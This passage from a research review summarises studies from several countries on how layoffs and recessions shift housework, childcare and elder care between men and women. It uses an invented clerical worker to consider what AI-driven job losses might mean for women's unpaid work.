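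A German husband may therefore do more housework when he has more free time, but hardly change how much he does when his wife's free time changes. If he did little cooking before she lost her job, he has little to cut back on afterwards.

### Layoffs in Britain and Australia

The most recent panel study, *Gender norms and household responses to economic shocks* (Di Tella and Uccioli, 2026), uses surveys that followed British households from 1991 to 2019. It tracks the hours of people who said an employer had dismissed them or made them redundant, from five years before the layoff to ten years after. The comparison group is couples in which neither partner was ever laid off, which removes changes that affected everyone, such as the general decline in housework.

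In the year of the layoff and the year after, women did 1.2 more hours of housework a week and men 1.1 more, while their partners cut back by about half an hour or less. These figures are much smaller than the American ones mainly because many of the people had already found new work. Average paid hours fell by only about 10 a week for both sexes. Gough and Killewald measured housework only while someone was unemployed, whereas the British averages include everyone who had been through a layoff. The British survey also asked about housework only every other year, and the researchers filled each missing year with the average of the years on either side, which would blur a sudden jump.

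Two to ten years after the layoff, women were still doing 1.0 extra hours of housework and men 0.8. This difference is well within the margin of error. It also matches the difference in their paid work, since more women than men were still without a job. Both women and men did about 11 extra minutes of housework for each hour of paid work they were still missing.

The results for men and women differ more on a second measure. Di Tella and Uccioli measured the share of four tasks (shopping, cooking, cleaning and washing) that each person said they mostly did themselves. After a layoff, this share rose by about 4 percentage points for women and 2 for men, and the increase lasted only for women. An unemployed man who cooks on weekdays may add as many hours of housework as a woman would, but his wife may still plan the meals and go back to cooking them when he finds a job.

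After a layoff, women with progressive views took on just as much responsibility for household tasks as women with traditional views, though they were more likely to return to paid work. The researchers classified people's views by their answers to statements such as one that a young child suffers if its mother works.

Foster and Stratton (2017), in *Do Significant Labor Market Events Change Who Does the Chores?*, studied 4,828 Australian couples between 2001 and 2014. They looked at people who had been fired or made redundant in the previous year, and at people who had won a promotion or moved to a new job. The housework measure covered only routine chores, from cooking to ironing. Comparing each couple with itself over time, they found that men did about 0.7 more hours of housework a week after losing a job this way, and women 0.8 more. In neither case did the partner's housework change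 by a clearly measurable amount.

Foster and Stratton then added each partner's paid hours to the model, and the effect of a dismissal on the dismissed person's housework fell to about zero, as the time-availability theory implies. The relative-resources theory implies that housework would rise by more than the change in paid hours explains, but it did not.

The results for promotions were different. After a woman's promotion, she did 0.9 fewer hours of housework and her partner did 0.3 more, and about half of each change remained when the model held paid hours constant. Foster and Stratton interpret the remainder as a gain in her bargaining power. Promoted women may instead have been able to afford more help, and women did report that couples spent slightly more on eating out after a promotion. Either way, the evidence from women's promotions supports the relative resources theory more than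 the evidence from job loss does.

Dismissals made no measurable difference to housework in couples where both partners had paid work. This is partly because a dismissed person had to be back in a job to count as a member of a two-earner couple. Foster and Stratton suggest that such couples also have less room to change how much housework they do. They were about twice as likely as other couples to pay for cleaning, and probably already did little optional housework.

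In the Australian data, couples cut their spending on eating out by $4 to $6 a week after the man was dismissed, from an average of about $65. Their spending did not clearly change after the woman was dismissed. Men usually earn more, so this fits the idea that lost pay leads couples to cook more at home, although a few dollars a week cannot account for much cooking.

Two checks make the Australian estimates more credible. The first compared the survey answers with a national diary survey. Men reported 6.0 hours of housework a week, against 4.6 in the diaries, and women reported 16.6, against 17.0. A constant exaggeration by men would not affect the estimates. The second check found that changes in housework did not generally predict who would later lose a job or win a promotion. The exception was that women in two-earner couples who had increased their housework were more likely to lose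 their jobs in the following year, but one such result among more than twenty tests could easily arise by chance.

### Housework and national unemployment in Europe

*Unemployment and the Division of Housework in Europe*, by Van der Lippe, Treas and Norbutas, uses a larger sample of 29,312 people living with a partner in 28 European countries, surveyed in 2004 or 2010. Unemployed men did 3.8 more hours of housework a week than employed men, and unemployed women did 6.3 more than employed women. These differences are close to the American ones, but the study did not follow anyone over time, so some of the unemployed people may always have done more housework. The differences shrank to 3.3 hours for men and 4.4 for women when the researchers took account of education, income, working hours and attitudes.

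The national unemployment rate made a difference only for women. Van der Lippe and colleagues estimate that an unemployed woman did about 3 more hours of housework a week than other women in a country with 4% unemployment, and about 5 more in a country with 12%. The gap grows because other women do less housework in high-unemployment countries, though why they do so is unclear. For each extra percentage point of national unemployment, they did about 22 minutes less a week, while unemployed women did about 6 minutes less. These estimates point away from the researchers' suggestion that unemployed women economise more when jobs are scarce.

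These data give little reason to expect AI to add more to women's unpaid work if it eliminates many jobs at once than if it eliminates them gradually. That would happen if unemployed women did much more housework when jobs were scarce.

Unemployed men's extra housework was about 1.6 hours greater in 2010, after the financial crisis, than in 2004. The increase may be partly due to a change in the survey question. In 2004 people estimated their household's total housework and then their own share of it, while in 2010 they reported only their own hours.

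### Why the American and German results differ

The simplest explanation is that German wives had fewer paid hours to lose. Part-time work was common among West German mothers, which Jessen and colleagues attribute to scarce childcare, schools that offered little afternoon care and the taxation of married couples. This difference in hours can have a large effect on the comparison, so the table shows roughly how many minutes of housework a person added for each hour of paid work lost.

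| Data | Husbands | Wives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, during unemployment (assuming 40 and 35 paid hours lost) | 5 | 11 | Gough and Killewald |
| Australia, for any change in paid hours | 4 | 9.5 | Foster and Stratton |
| Britain, first two years after a layoff | 6 | 7 | Di Tella and Uccioli |
| Britain, two to ten years after | 11 | 11 | Di Tella and Uccioli |

If a German wife lost a 20-hour job and a German husband a 40-hour one, at the American rates she would add 3.7 hours of housework and he would add 3.3, so the large American difference would almost disappear. At the rates for Britain in the first two years, she would add 2.3 hours and he would add 4.0, which matches the German pattern of husbands adding more. The German result therefore requires husbands and wives to respond to free time at more similar rates than they did in the United States, but it does not require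 husbands who are unusually keen on housework.

Part-time work could also explain why German wives cut back more on housework when their husbands lost a job. Gough and Killewald suggest that part-time workers may have reduced their housework most because they had room to take on more paid hours. However, Ehlert found in *Couples’ Strategies after Job Loss in West Germany and the United States* that wives made up less of the lost income when the husband had been the main earner.

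Differences in measurement probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. The German data included repairs and other tasks typical of men, and unemployed husbands increased their work most on those tasks. The American question probably missed some of that work. But unemployed German husbands also did substantially more routine chores, so measurement cannot be the whole explanation.

Benefits and taxes probably matter less. German unemployment insurance replaces 60% of lost net pay, or 67% for parents, and usually lasts longer than American benefits. A couple that loses less income has less reason to cook and clean to save money. But the benefit rules are the same for husbands and wives, so they could shrink both spouses' responses without changing which is larger. Joint taxation affects spouses less equally. It taxes a lower-earning wife's wages at a higher rate than she would pay if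 single, so the couple loses less take-home pay when she loses her job. The United States also taxes most married couples jointly, though, so the two countries differ in degree.

The age of the American data does not settle why the American and German findings differ. Husbands may have become more willing to do housework since the 1980s, but the American pattern was the same in 1993–2007 as in earlier years, and that period overlaps with most of the German study. *Employment Configurations and Married Couples' Housework Time*, a 2026 conference paper, uses newer American diaries, from 2003 to 2024, to compare couples by who has a job. Because it compares different people, it cannot show how a particular couple changed after a layoff.

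Some couples also drop out of panel studies because they separate. In Germany, a man's involuntary job loss raises the risk that his partnership will end within three years by almost 65%, according to *The disparate effects of employment uncertainty on life course outcomes* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Oslo. The exception was men with egalitarian attitudes, who did more housework and childcare than other men. If couples are more likely to separate when an unemployed husband does little at home, data on the couples who stay together will overstate how much unemployed husbands do on average. The American and British figures could have the same problem, since those studies also measure partners only while they live together.

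### Do some unemployed husbands do less housework than before?

Unemployed husbands did more housework on average in all of these studies. But two findings seem to support gender display, the idea that a husband who loses his job does less housework while his wife does more.

The first comes from the European comparison, in which women with an unemployed partner did 1.1 more hours of housework than women whose partner had a job. That result appears only when the model holds the partner's paid hours constant, but an unemployed man's paid hours have fallen. In the same model, a husband's drop from 40 paid hours to none reduces his wife's housework by about 1.7 hours. Together, the two effects leave her doing about half an hour less. The simplest version of the model, which leaves out paid hours, also shows slightly less housework for these wives, though the difference is not statistically significant.

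Foster and Stratton looked separately at Australian couples in which the woman had no more than a high school education and the man no more than a trade qualification. In these couples, 34% of people agreed that men should earn the money and women should look after the home, against 14% in couples where both partners had degrees. After a man in this group lost his job, his partner did about an hour more housework a week and he did slightly less, although only her increase was even marginally statistically significant. In couples where both partners had paid work, both changes were significant.

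But here too the model held paid hours constant, so it shows that the less-educated men did less housework than expected given their extra free time, not that they did less than before. Dismissed men in the whole sample lost an average of about 9.5 paid hours a week. At 4 minutes of housework per lost hour, that alone would add about 0.6 hours of housework, more than enough to cancel the estimated drop of 0.2 hours. Moreover, Foster and Stratton used education as a stand-in for attitudes, but less-educated couples also differ from others in income and in the kinds of jobs they lose.

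Weekend housework provides stronger evidence for gender norms in their milder form. Ribeiro, Coelho and Ferreira Valente (2015) compared 643 Portuguese couples in which both partners worked full time with 160 in which one partner was unemployed. Unemployed men did more housework than employed men only on weekdays, while unemployed women did more than employed women on both weekdays and weekends. The sample is small and the study did not follow couples over time. Still, unemployed people have no more free time on a Saturday than people who work Monday to Friday, so time availability cannot easily explain why the women did more on weekends too. A survey covering only weekdays would therefore exaggerate how much extra housework unemployed husbands do.

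## Does lost paid work turn into more care for children and older relatives?

Fathers who lose a job usually spend more time looking after their children until they find work again. The evidence on mothers is contradictory. Job loss has a tiny average effect on care for older relatives because few people who lose a job become carers, but those who do may each take on more than eight hours of care a week. Most studies that follow couples after a layoff leave out direct care, so there is less evidence on it than on housework.

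### German fathers and mothers

The most detailed study of childcare is *Suddenly a Stay-at-Home Dad?* by Hennecke and Pape (2020). They followed 6,928 fathers who lived with a child aged 14 or under, using the Socio-Economic Panel, the German survey that Voßemer and Heyne used to study housework. In 1,210 cases, a father had lost his job through a dismissal or plant closure and was still unemployed at his next interview, on average 4.7 months later. Participants report every year how many hours they spend on childcare, housework and other activities on a normal weekday, and every second year they also report their hours for Saturdays and Sundays.

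The fathers' paid work fell by more than six hours a day. Their childcare rose by 1.2 hours per weekday, from about 2.1, and their housework by 1.7 hours, from about 2.2. Together, these increases added 14.5 hours of unpaid care work a week, nearly half of the time freed by the layoff. Housework accounted for 8.5 of those hours, well above the 3.2 hours that Gough and Killewald found for American husbands, but about two thirds of it was errands, repairs and gardening. Routine chores rose by just under 3 hours a week.

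The fathers' childcare and housework did not change measurably at weekends, as the time-availability theory predicts for men who had worked from Monday to Friday. If lost earnings had weakened their bargaining position, they should have done more at weekends too. Hennecke and Pape therefore attribute the weekday increase to free time and a tighter budget. But the fathers already spent about 4.5 hours on childcare on each weekend day, which left less room for an increase than on weekdays.

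Couples' responses also varied with who had a job. The table shows the change in each parent's childcare, in hours per weekday, compared with the year before the father lost his job.

| Time | Father | Mother | Father's childcare | Mother's childcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the job loss | Unemployed | No job | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| After the job loss | Unemployed | Employed | +1.1 | −1.4 |
| 1–2 years later | Unemployed | No job | +0.8 | +1.0 |
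| 1–2 years later | Unemployed | Employed | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| 1–2 years later | Employed | No job | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 1–2 years later | Employed | Employed | −0.2 | −0.5 |

When the mother had a job, the father's extra childcare replaced hers almost hour for hour, but when she had none, both parents did more. However, the table shows the mother's job status at each interview, and some mothers had started or left a job since the year before the layoff. One or two years later, mothers without a job were doing an hour more childcare per weekday whether or not the father had found work. This suggests that part of the difference between the mothers comes from changes in their own employment, or a new baby, rather than a response to the father's unemployment.

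Fathers who found new jobs did less childcare than before they were laid off. The drop was largest when the mother had no job, and in those families the father also did 0.9 hours less on each weekend day. Hennecke and Pape suggest that men in a new job put in extra effort to prove themselves. Childcare stayed high only among men who remained out of work, mainly those whose partners had jobs. Three to four years after the layoff, these men were still doing almost 0.9 hours more per weekday.

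This study does not count fathers as unemployed if they went back to work before the interview. That could distort the results if fathers who like being at home take longer to find a job. The immediate increases remained when Hennecke and Pape checked for this by looking only at layoffs in the three months before the interview. They also remained when only plant closures were counted, which have little to do with an individual employee's behavior. Childcare increased more among fathers of children aged up to six, especially if the children did not attend daycare.

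*Fathers' caregiving time before and after the COVID-19 pandemic* tracked 421 fathers at intervals of several years and found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Men who went from full employment to partial or no employment did modestly more routine care, while men who moved into full employment during the years spanning the pandemic reduced their routine care by a larger amount. The study included employment changes for any reason, not only layoffs.

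The newest German evidence shows a much smaller average increase. Schäper, Wrohlich and Zinn (2026), in *Short-time Work and Unemployment*, matched 3,628 people who had lost a job involuntarily with similar people who had not, using data up to 2023. Among those with children, childcare rose by 0.28 hours per weekday in the first year and then returned to about its old level. The figure is far below 1.2 hours because it includes people who were already back at work and averages fathers and mothers together. Fathers increased their childcare by about 44%, while mothers showed no systematic change.

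### Do unemployed mothers do more childcare?

Hennecke and Pape also estimated that a mother's job loss had small effects on her childcare and housework and no clear effect on the father's. They had few cases, because 30% of the mothers in their sample were outside the labour force. Schäper and colleagues' result for mothers is consistent with these estimates. But American research from 2008, which Berik and Kongar summarise, found that unemployed women spent twice as much time on caregiving as employed women, while unemployed men spent only slightly more than employed men.

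The German studies are better evidence of what a layoff changes because they follow the same people, while the American figures compare different people. However, many German mothers work part time, and if a mother's job fits into the school day, losing it frees hours when her children are not at home.

Berik and Kongar describe another reason why mothers' childcare might hardly change. As American mothers took on more paid work from the 1970s, they cut their housework but kept up their time with their children, and even increased it after 1985. A mother who never cut back on childcare for her job has less to restore when the job ends, so her extra time would go into housework instead. This fits Schäper and colleagues' German data, in which women's housework rose by about 19% after a job loss but their childcare did not change.

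If a payroll clerk who loses her job responds as the German mothers did, the gap between her childcare and her husband's will barely widen, but it will widen a great deal if she responds as the American comparison implies. No study in either country has followed enough mothers through layoffs from full-time jobs to settle this.

### American parents when state unemployment rises

Morrill and Pabilonia (2015), in *What effects do macroeconomic conditions have on the time couples with children spend together?*, combined American time diaries from 2003–2010 with each state's unemployment rate. The time that parents spent together as a couple fell as unemployment rose to about 9%, then increased as unemployment rose further.

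An earlier version of *What Effects do Macroeconomic Conditions Have on Families' Time Together?* reports that as unemployment rose, fathers spent more time without their wives present on "enriching" childcare, such as socialising with children or taking them to cultural events. Berik and Kongar report that this increase appeared once a state's unemployment rate passed 8%, and that mothers' total time with their children did not change. Morrill and Pabilonia attribute the increase to more mothers working at weekends and other unusual hours, with fathers taking over while they were out. The pattern was similar in couples where both parents had jobs, which supports the idea that work schedules mattered as well as unemployment.

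*The effect of macroeconomic conditions on parental time with children* also links higher unemployment to fathers spending more time with children aged 0 to 4 and somewhat less with older children. The increase was statistically significant only for white, married and college-educated fathers. Mothers' total time with their children again stayed the same.

These studies reveal little about what happens in a family after a layoff. If unemployment among fathers rose from 5% to 9%, and each newly unemployed father did 6 more hours of childcare a week, as in Germany, the average for all fathers would rise by only 14 minutes a week. Mothers' average could therefore stay flat even if unemployed mothers were doing far more childcare than before.

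### Care for parents and other older relatives

The effect of job loss on care for older relatives is hard to measure because caring for a relative can also lead to job loss. A woman whose father has a stroke, for example, may miss work to care for him and lose her job. Fischer, Haan and Salazar Sanchez (2022), in *The effect of unemployment on care provision*, avoided this problem by studying German plant closures, in which people lose their jobs whether or not they have a sick parent. They compared these workers with a group weighted to resemble them.

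Unemployment raised the probability of giving informal care, meaning unpaid care by family or friends, by 2.9 percentage points. Averaged over everyone who became unemployed, time spent on care rose by about 0.05 hours per weekday, or 15 minutes over a working week, but most of them gave no care. If all the extra time came from the 2.9% who became carers, each gave about 1.7 hours per weekday, or 8.6 hours over a working week. Both men and women gave more care, and the effect was largest for women with little education.

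American studies have relied on state unemployment rates. *The Cyclicality of Informal Care* (Mommaerts and Truskinovsky, 2017) used time diaries to measure who gave care and a separate survey of older Americans to measure who received it. When a state's unemployment rate was one percentage point higher, the share of people giving informal care was 0.5 points higher, and 0.8 points higher among those aged 40 to 64. The share of people aged 75 to 84 who received it was 0.87 points higher. The finding is more credible because the estimates from two independent surveys are nearly the same.

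The extra care came from adult children helping their parents, mostly with chores, errands, transport and medication. Help with bathing, eating and getting out of bed did not consistently change. Those needs can't wait until an adult child has time, so someone was presumably already meeting them.

The American effect is too large to come only from people who had lost their jobs. A one-point rise in unemployment puts one more worker in a hundred out of work, so for the share of carers to rise by 0.5 points, about half of the newly unemployed would have to become carers, compared with 3 in 100 in Germany. Most of the increase must therefore come from people who still had jobs but worked fewer hours, people who had stopped looking for work, or families who could no longer afford paid help. Applying the American figures directly to displaced clerical workers would be a mistake.

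*Informal Care and the Great Recession* (2015) uses a survey of older Europeans and finds that informal care became more available after the 2008 downturn, mainly from people who did not live with the person they cared for. Such carers are often grown-up children.

In the published version of Mommaerts and Truskinovsky's *The cyclicality of informal care* (2020), care from spouses fell during downturns among people in their sixties, some of whom may have stayed in paid work longer to make up for lost savings. A recession can therefore shift the care of an older person from a spouse to a daughter or son.

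*Unemployment and parent-adult child relationships* (2025) follows Germans through 14 rounds of a family survey and finds that parents gave their adult children more emotional, practical and material support after the children lost a job. A 30-year-old clerk who loses her job may well receive more help from her mother than she gives her.

### Daughters, sons and clerical workers

*The "Demise of the Caregiving Daughter"?* (2023) finds that daughters give their parents more care than sons do in European countries where far fewer women than men have jobs. Parents with daughters also use less professional care in those countries. Where the employment gap is narrow, having daughters makes no difference to parents' use of professional care. If AI removed enough women's jobs to widen the gap, some of the reliance on daughters might return, though a comparison between countries cannot establish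 that.

Within countries, who cares for older parents also depends on other family duties. According to *Competing demands on adult children*, women are more likely than men to care for a parent, and people with a dependent child at home are less likely to do so. Older adult children have more capacity to help because their own children have often grown up. A woman who loses her job in her thirties is therefore more likely to spend the extra time on her children, while a woman in her fifties is more likely to spend it on her parents.

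Clerical workers are often at the age when their parents need help. In the United States, the average carer for an older person is a woman in her fifties, according to Mommaerts and Truskinovsky, and *Does Work Affect Adult Children's Informal Care Supply?* (2016) reports that adult children provide half of all informal care hours. The vulnerable occupations on Manning and Aguirre's list tend to have many workers over 55. If all 5.2 million women in these occupations became unemployed and responded as the German workers did, about 150,000 more women would be caring for a relative, for about 8 or 9 hours a week each. The number could be higher because many of them are at the peak age for caring and because the German effect was largest for less-educated women.

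### From bought care to home care

A household that loses a wage may also take over care it used to buy. Mommaerts and Truskinovsky set out the choice for a daughter with a frail parent in a short equation:

g′(h) = w × Q / P

Here h is the hours of care she gives, and g′(h) is the value to her parent of one more hour. Her hourly wage is w, and P and Q are the price and quality of an hour of professional care. An hour at work earns enough to buy w/P hours of professional care, so she should give care herself only as long as another hour of her care is worth at least as much as the professional care that an hour's pay would buy. Each further hour is worth less, because the simple tasks run out and the remaining ones need more skill.

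Suppose Anna, the invented payroll clerk, also pays $25 an hour for six hours of help a week for her mother. While she earns $20 an hour, an hour's pay buys 0.8 hours of help, so it makes sense to hire someone for any task at which Anna is less than 80% as good as the helper. After the layoff, she gives up only free time to provide care herself. If she values that time at $5 an hour, the threshold falls to 20%, and she takes over nearly everything except tasks that need training.

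The best evidence on the size of this switch for childcare comes from Hennecke and Pape. When both parents were at home after the father's layoff, the share of families using outside childcare fell by 5.8 percentage points, and spending on it fell too. When the mother had a job, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. One or two years later, if both parents were working, use of outside care was 5.9 percentage points higher than before the layoff. Hiring of cleaners and other domestic help hardly changed.

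The switch away from outside care explains only a small part of the extra childcare. Couples with both parents at home did an average of 2.1 more hours of childcare per weekday between them. Even if every family that gave up outside care had been using it for eight hours a day, that would account for less than half an hour of the increase. Some families will have cut their hours of outside care without giving it up, but much of the rest is probably time when both parents were with the children at once, which the survey counts twice.

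German families also save little by taking a child out of nursery. Public daycare is very cheap and nearly all children over three attend it, so the families who switched were probably giving up babysitters or help from grandparents. In countries where parents pay most of the cost of nursery, losing a wage would give them a stronger reason to take a child out, and the switch could be much larger.

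Evidence is mixed on whether older people use less professional care when unemployment rises. In research on German nursing-home prices, Haan found that higher unemployment moved people with mild impairments from nursing homes to care at home by visiting professionals or relatives. In a 2017 draft, Mommaerts and Truskinovsky reported that fewer older Americans lived in nursing homes during downturns and that adult children gave their parents less money towards care, which would mean that families were replacing money with time. But in the published version, they found little corresponding change in the use of professional care. In the United States, much of the extra help may have met previously unmet needs.

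Giving up paid care also makes it less worthwhile to return to work. In her old job Anna took home $700 a week and spent $270 of it on the after-school club and her mother's helper. She kept $430, or about $12 for each hour worked. Displaced workers often have to accept lower pay. In Schäper and colleagues' data, those who found new jobs earned about 10% less an hour in the first year and 15% less in the third. If Anna's best offer is 25 hours a week at $17 an hour, she would take home $425. After paying for the same care again, she would keep $155, or about $6 an hour. The club may also have given her child's place to someone else.

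Studies of women who become carers find large losses of paid work in some places. Using data from 24 European countries, Barszczewski, Milstein and colleagues (2025) find in *How do women respond to increased care needs of their parents?* that women whose parents were in poor health were 5% to 13% more likely to give care. Women who took on care cut their paid work by 30% to 70% in southern, western, central and eastern Europe. *Informal care and long-term labor market outcomes* finds that caring in Germany reduces a woman's chance of working full time by 4 percentage points, and that the reduction lasts. *Caught between two stools* finds that German welfare recipients had worse job prospects while they were caring, but that their prospects recovered when the care ended.

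In these studies, a relative's illness usually led to the care, and the care led to less paid work. A displaced worker has already lost her job, so the same pressures would lead her to search longer or take a job with fewer hours. These pressures may be weaker where public care is good. Using Norwegian registers, Lizardi found that a lone parent's approaching death or move to a nursing home increased short absences from work, particularly among daughters, but had no noticeable effect on overall employment and earnings.

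## What happened to unpaid work in the recessions of 2007–09 and 2020?

Most layoffs in the panel studies happened in ordinary years, when most other people kept their jobs. If AI removes many jobs at once, recessions may be a closer comparison. The 2007–09 recession hit men's jobs first, and the 2020 one hit women's harder. In 2007–09, Americans put about a third of their lost paid hours into unpaid work, yet the unpaid work gap between mothers and fathers narrowed only briefly, mainly because mothers did less. In the English lockdown of 2020, mothers who stopped paid work did far more childcare and housework than fathers who stopped. But the government had also closed the schools, so the English figures are a poor guide to how much unpaid work an AI layoff would add.

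### Whose jobs disappeared

In most American recessions since 1949, men's unemployment has risen at least as much as women's, according to *The Role of Women's Employment in Recent Recessions* (Doepke, 2023). In 2007–09, men's rose by about 2 percentage points more than women's. Alon, Coskun and colleagues (2022) found in *From Mancession to Shecession* that men's work also fluctuates more than women's with the economy in most of the 28 rich countries studied. The main reason is that construction and manufacturing, where most workers are men, shrink fastest in an ordinary recession, while the mostly female workforce of schools and hospitals hardly shrinks.

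In 2020, American women's unemployment rate rose by almost 3 percentage points more than men's. Shutdown orders and fear of infection emptied restaurants and hotels, where many women work. School closures further reduced mothers' employment. Two months into the recession, employment had fallen by over 5 percentage points more among women with children under 18 than among men with children. Among people without children, the difference between women and men stayed small.

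Mothers lost work partly because of the kinds of jobs they held. When Alon and colleagues compared people in the same industries and occupations, employment fell about equally among mothers and fathers of preschool children. But mothers of school-age children still cut their hours by almost 9% more than fathers did. Industry, occupation and childcare together explain less than half of the gap between American women's and men's losses. Doepke suggests that some women may have left work to care for older relatives or to avoid infection.

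Women who could work from home lost no more work than men who could, and nearly all office workers worked from home during the pandemic. Anna, the invented payroll clerk, would probably have kept her job in 2020 and done it from home, while a waitress, whose job is less threatened by AI, lost hers. Neither recession therefore fell mainly on the clerical workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI.

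### Where the lost hours went in 2007–09

The best-known estimates come from *Time Use during the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013), which used the American Time Use Survey for 2003 to 2010 and covered people aged 18 to 65. Between the years before the recession and the recession itself, average paid work fell by 2.1 hours a week and leisure rose by 1.7, while housework, shopping and similar tasks hardly changed. But Americans had been doing less housework every year before the recession. If that decline would otherwise have continued, people did more housework during the recession than they would have done without it, and a simple comparison of the two periods would overstate how much of the lost work became leisure.

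The researchers removed such national trends by comparing states. In simplified form, they estimated:

change in activity(s,t) = α − β × change in paid work(s,t) + period effects + controls

Here s is a state and t is a two-year period. The period effects absorb changes common to all states, and β is the fraction of each lost paid hour that went into the activity. Suppose paid work falls by 3 hours a week in Nevada and by 1 hour in Nebraska, while housework rises by 0.3 hours in Nevada and falls by 0.3 hours in Nebraska. Nevada lost 2 more hours of paid work than Nebraska and gained 0.6 more hours of housework, so β is 0.3, even though housework did not change on average across the two states.

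The table gives the main results, with the hours they would imply for someone who lost a 35-hour job.

| Activity | Share of lost paid hours | Hours a week from a 35-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, cleaning, laundry and similar | 11.7% | 4.1 |
| Shopping and errands | 7.5% | 2.6 |
| Repairs, garden and home upkeep | 6.1% | 2.1 |
| Care of other adults | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| Childcare | 4.7% | 1.6 |
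| Sleep | 21.4% | 7.5 |
| Television | 11.6% | 4.1 |
| Other leisure and personal care | 17.8% | 6.2 |
| Education, own medical care, civic activities | 12.2% | 4.3 |
| Job search and informal earning | 2.1% | 0.7 |

Unpaid care work (the first five rows) took up 35% of the lost paid hours, and leisure, including sleep, took up 51%. These are state averages, so they combine people who lost their jobs with people whose jobs had not changed. They also include both spouses' hours when a wife took a job because her husband was laid off. The estimates are good evidence of what happens when a population loses paid work, but the last column is only a rough guide to one clerk's week.

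*Time Use During Recessions* (2011), an earlier version of the study, gives separate results for men and women. Women put 12.8% of their lost paid hours into cooking, cleaning, laundry and similar tasks, and men put in 7.1%. That is about 8 minutes per lost hour for women and 4 for men, compared with 11 for unemployed wives and 5 for unemployed husbands in Gough and Killewald's panel study. In both studies, women added roughly twice as much as men. Women also put more of the lost time into sleep, while men put more into education and their own medical care. Berik and Kongar report from the same data that men spent more of the freed time than women on lawns, repairs and home improvement. For most other activities, the differences between the sexes could be due to chance.

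The earlier version also shows a larger shift into unpaid work during the recession. Housework, shopping, repairs and care of adults took up 38% of lost paid hours between 2007–08 and 2009–10, compared with 23% between 2005–06 and 2007–08, when national unemployment barely changed. Estimates from the recession could therefore overstate AI's effect on unpaid work if AI removes clerical jobs while the rest of the economy keeps growing.

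### American mothers and fathers, 2003–10

Berik and Kongar used the same diaries to study 13,439 married mothers and 11,991 married fathers living with a child under 18. Before the recession, the fathers did 21 more hours of paid work a week than the mothers, and the mothers did 20 more hours of unpaid work. The researchers wanted to know how much of the later change the recession caused.

They fitted a straight line to the hours parents spent on each activity from January 2003 to November 2007, extended it to the end of 2010 and subtracted it from the actual hours. Mothers' unpaid work averaged 42.5 hours a week before the recession and fell by 2.3 hours during it. Extending the line gave a fall of 0.8 hours, so they attributed the other 1.5 to the recession. The table shows the remaining changes, in hours a week. The second period, which they call the jobless recovery, began when the recession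 officially ended in June 2009, and its figures are further changes from the first period.

| | Paid work | Unpaid work | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers, December 2007 to June 2009 | +1.7 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| Fathers, December 2007 to June 2009 | −2.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Mothers, July 2009 to December 2010 | −1.3 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| Fathers, July 2009 to December 2010 | −3.2 | +1.1 | +1.3 |

The gap in unpaid work between mothers and fathers narrowed by 1.8 hours in the first period, and 1.5 hours of that came from mothers doing less. More mothers had taken full-time jobs, many probably to make up for lost or threatened family income, and they cut back on housework, shopping and childcare. Fathers did somewhat more childcare, mainly activities such as reading, homework and outings.

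In the second period, the share of fathers in the sample who were unemployed nearly doubled, from 3.6% to 6.9%. Yet the gap widened slightly, by 0.3 hours, because mothers' paid work fell back and their unpaid work rose again. Mothers and fathers each did about an hour more unpaid work. If husbands' free time were the main influence on the gap, it should have narrowed faster.

Even the temporary narrowing depends on which years are counted as the recession. Berik and Kongar found that it occurred only in 2008. When they counted 2009 and 2010 as the recession years, because most of the job losses came then, they found no narrowing.

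Over the whole three years, fathers lost 5.6 hours of paid work a week compared with the trend. They spent a quarter of that time (1.4 hours) on unpaid work and half (2.8 hours) on leisure, sleep and personal care. These shares are close to those that Aguiar and colleagues found for all adults with a different method. Before the recession, mothers and fathers did almost equal amounts of total work, paid and unpaid, as Burda, Hamermesh and Weil argued was true of rich countries in general. During the downturn, mothers' total rose by 4.5 hours relative to fathers'.

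The table also suggests that mothers' unpaid work rises by almost an hour for each hour their paid work falls, and vice versa, which would be bad news for women who lose clerical jobs. That is far more than the 11 minutes per hour in the American panel data and is probably too high. The changes for mothers after June 2009 are well within the margin of error, and the averages include mothers whose own jobs did not change.

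A straight line fitted to five years of data is also an unreliable way to predict the next three. For example, mothers' care for other adults hardly changed in the recession, staying close to one hour a week. Berik and Kongar report that the recession increased it by 0.7 hours, but only because the line predicted a fall to about 17 minutes, which seems unlikely for care that depends on how many relatives are ill.

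Kalil and Ziol-Guest used diaries from 2003 to 2011 in *The Great Recession and Married Parents' Use of Time* and reached a different result for fathers. They found that more fathers did some housework in the recession, but that fathers' average time on it fell by about 35 minutes a week. The two studies may agree more than they seem to, because before subtracting the trend, Berik and Kongar also found that fathers' housework and shopping fell, by about 44 minutes a week. Most of that fall continued an older decline.

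Researchers also disagree about which families changed their childcare. In *Gender, Socioeconomic Status, and Time Use of Married and Cohabiting Parents*, Kongar and Price found that parents' time with children moved with unemployment in poorer, Black and Hispanic households. The study of state unemployment rates described earlier found a significant increase only among white, married and college-educated fathers.

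The gap narrowed in 2008 mostly because mothers did more paid work. When men lose jobs, many of their wives can take on more paid hours because they work part time or not at all. This rise in one partner's paid work after the other loses a job is called the added-worker effect. Doepke points out that the effect is weaker when women lose jobs, because most husbands already work full time. If AI removes Anna's job, Mark cannot add many hours to his 40. So when mothers lose jobs, their unpaid work is likely to rise.

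### English parents in the 2020 lockdown

Andrew, Cattan and colleagues (2021), in *The gendered division of paid and domestic work under lockdown*, surveyed parents in England between 29 April and 15 May 2020. The study covers 3,591 couples with school-age children. One parent in each couple filled in an online diary for both partners, covering the previous weekday in one-hour slots. Parents could enter several activities in the same slot, so a father who cooked lunch while supervising homework was recorded as doing an hour of each. This makes the totals too high, but it should not distort the comparison between mothers and fathers unless one sex combined tasks more often.

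In May 2020, 55% of the parents who had jobs in February were still doing paid work, and mothers were 10 percentage points more likely than fathers to have stopped. Fathers recorded 8 hours of childcare and 2.2 hours of housework a day, and mothers recorded 2.4 more hours of childcare and 1.7 more hours of housework.

To see whether free time explained the difference, the researchers studied 884 couples in which both partners had worked and one had stopped. Mothers who had stopped did 1.5 hours more childcare and 1.2 hours more housework a day than fathers who had stopped. The comparison controlled for each person's occupation, industry, education, earlier working hours and earlier share of the housework.

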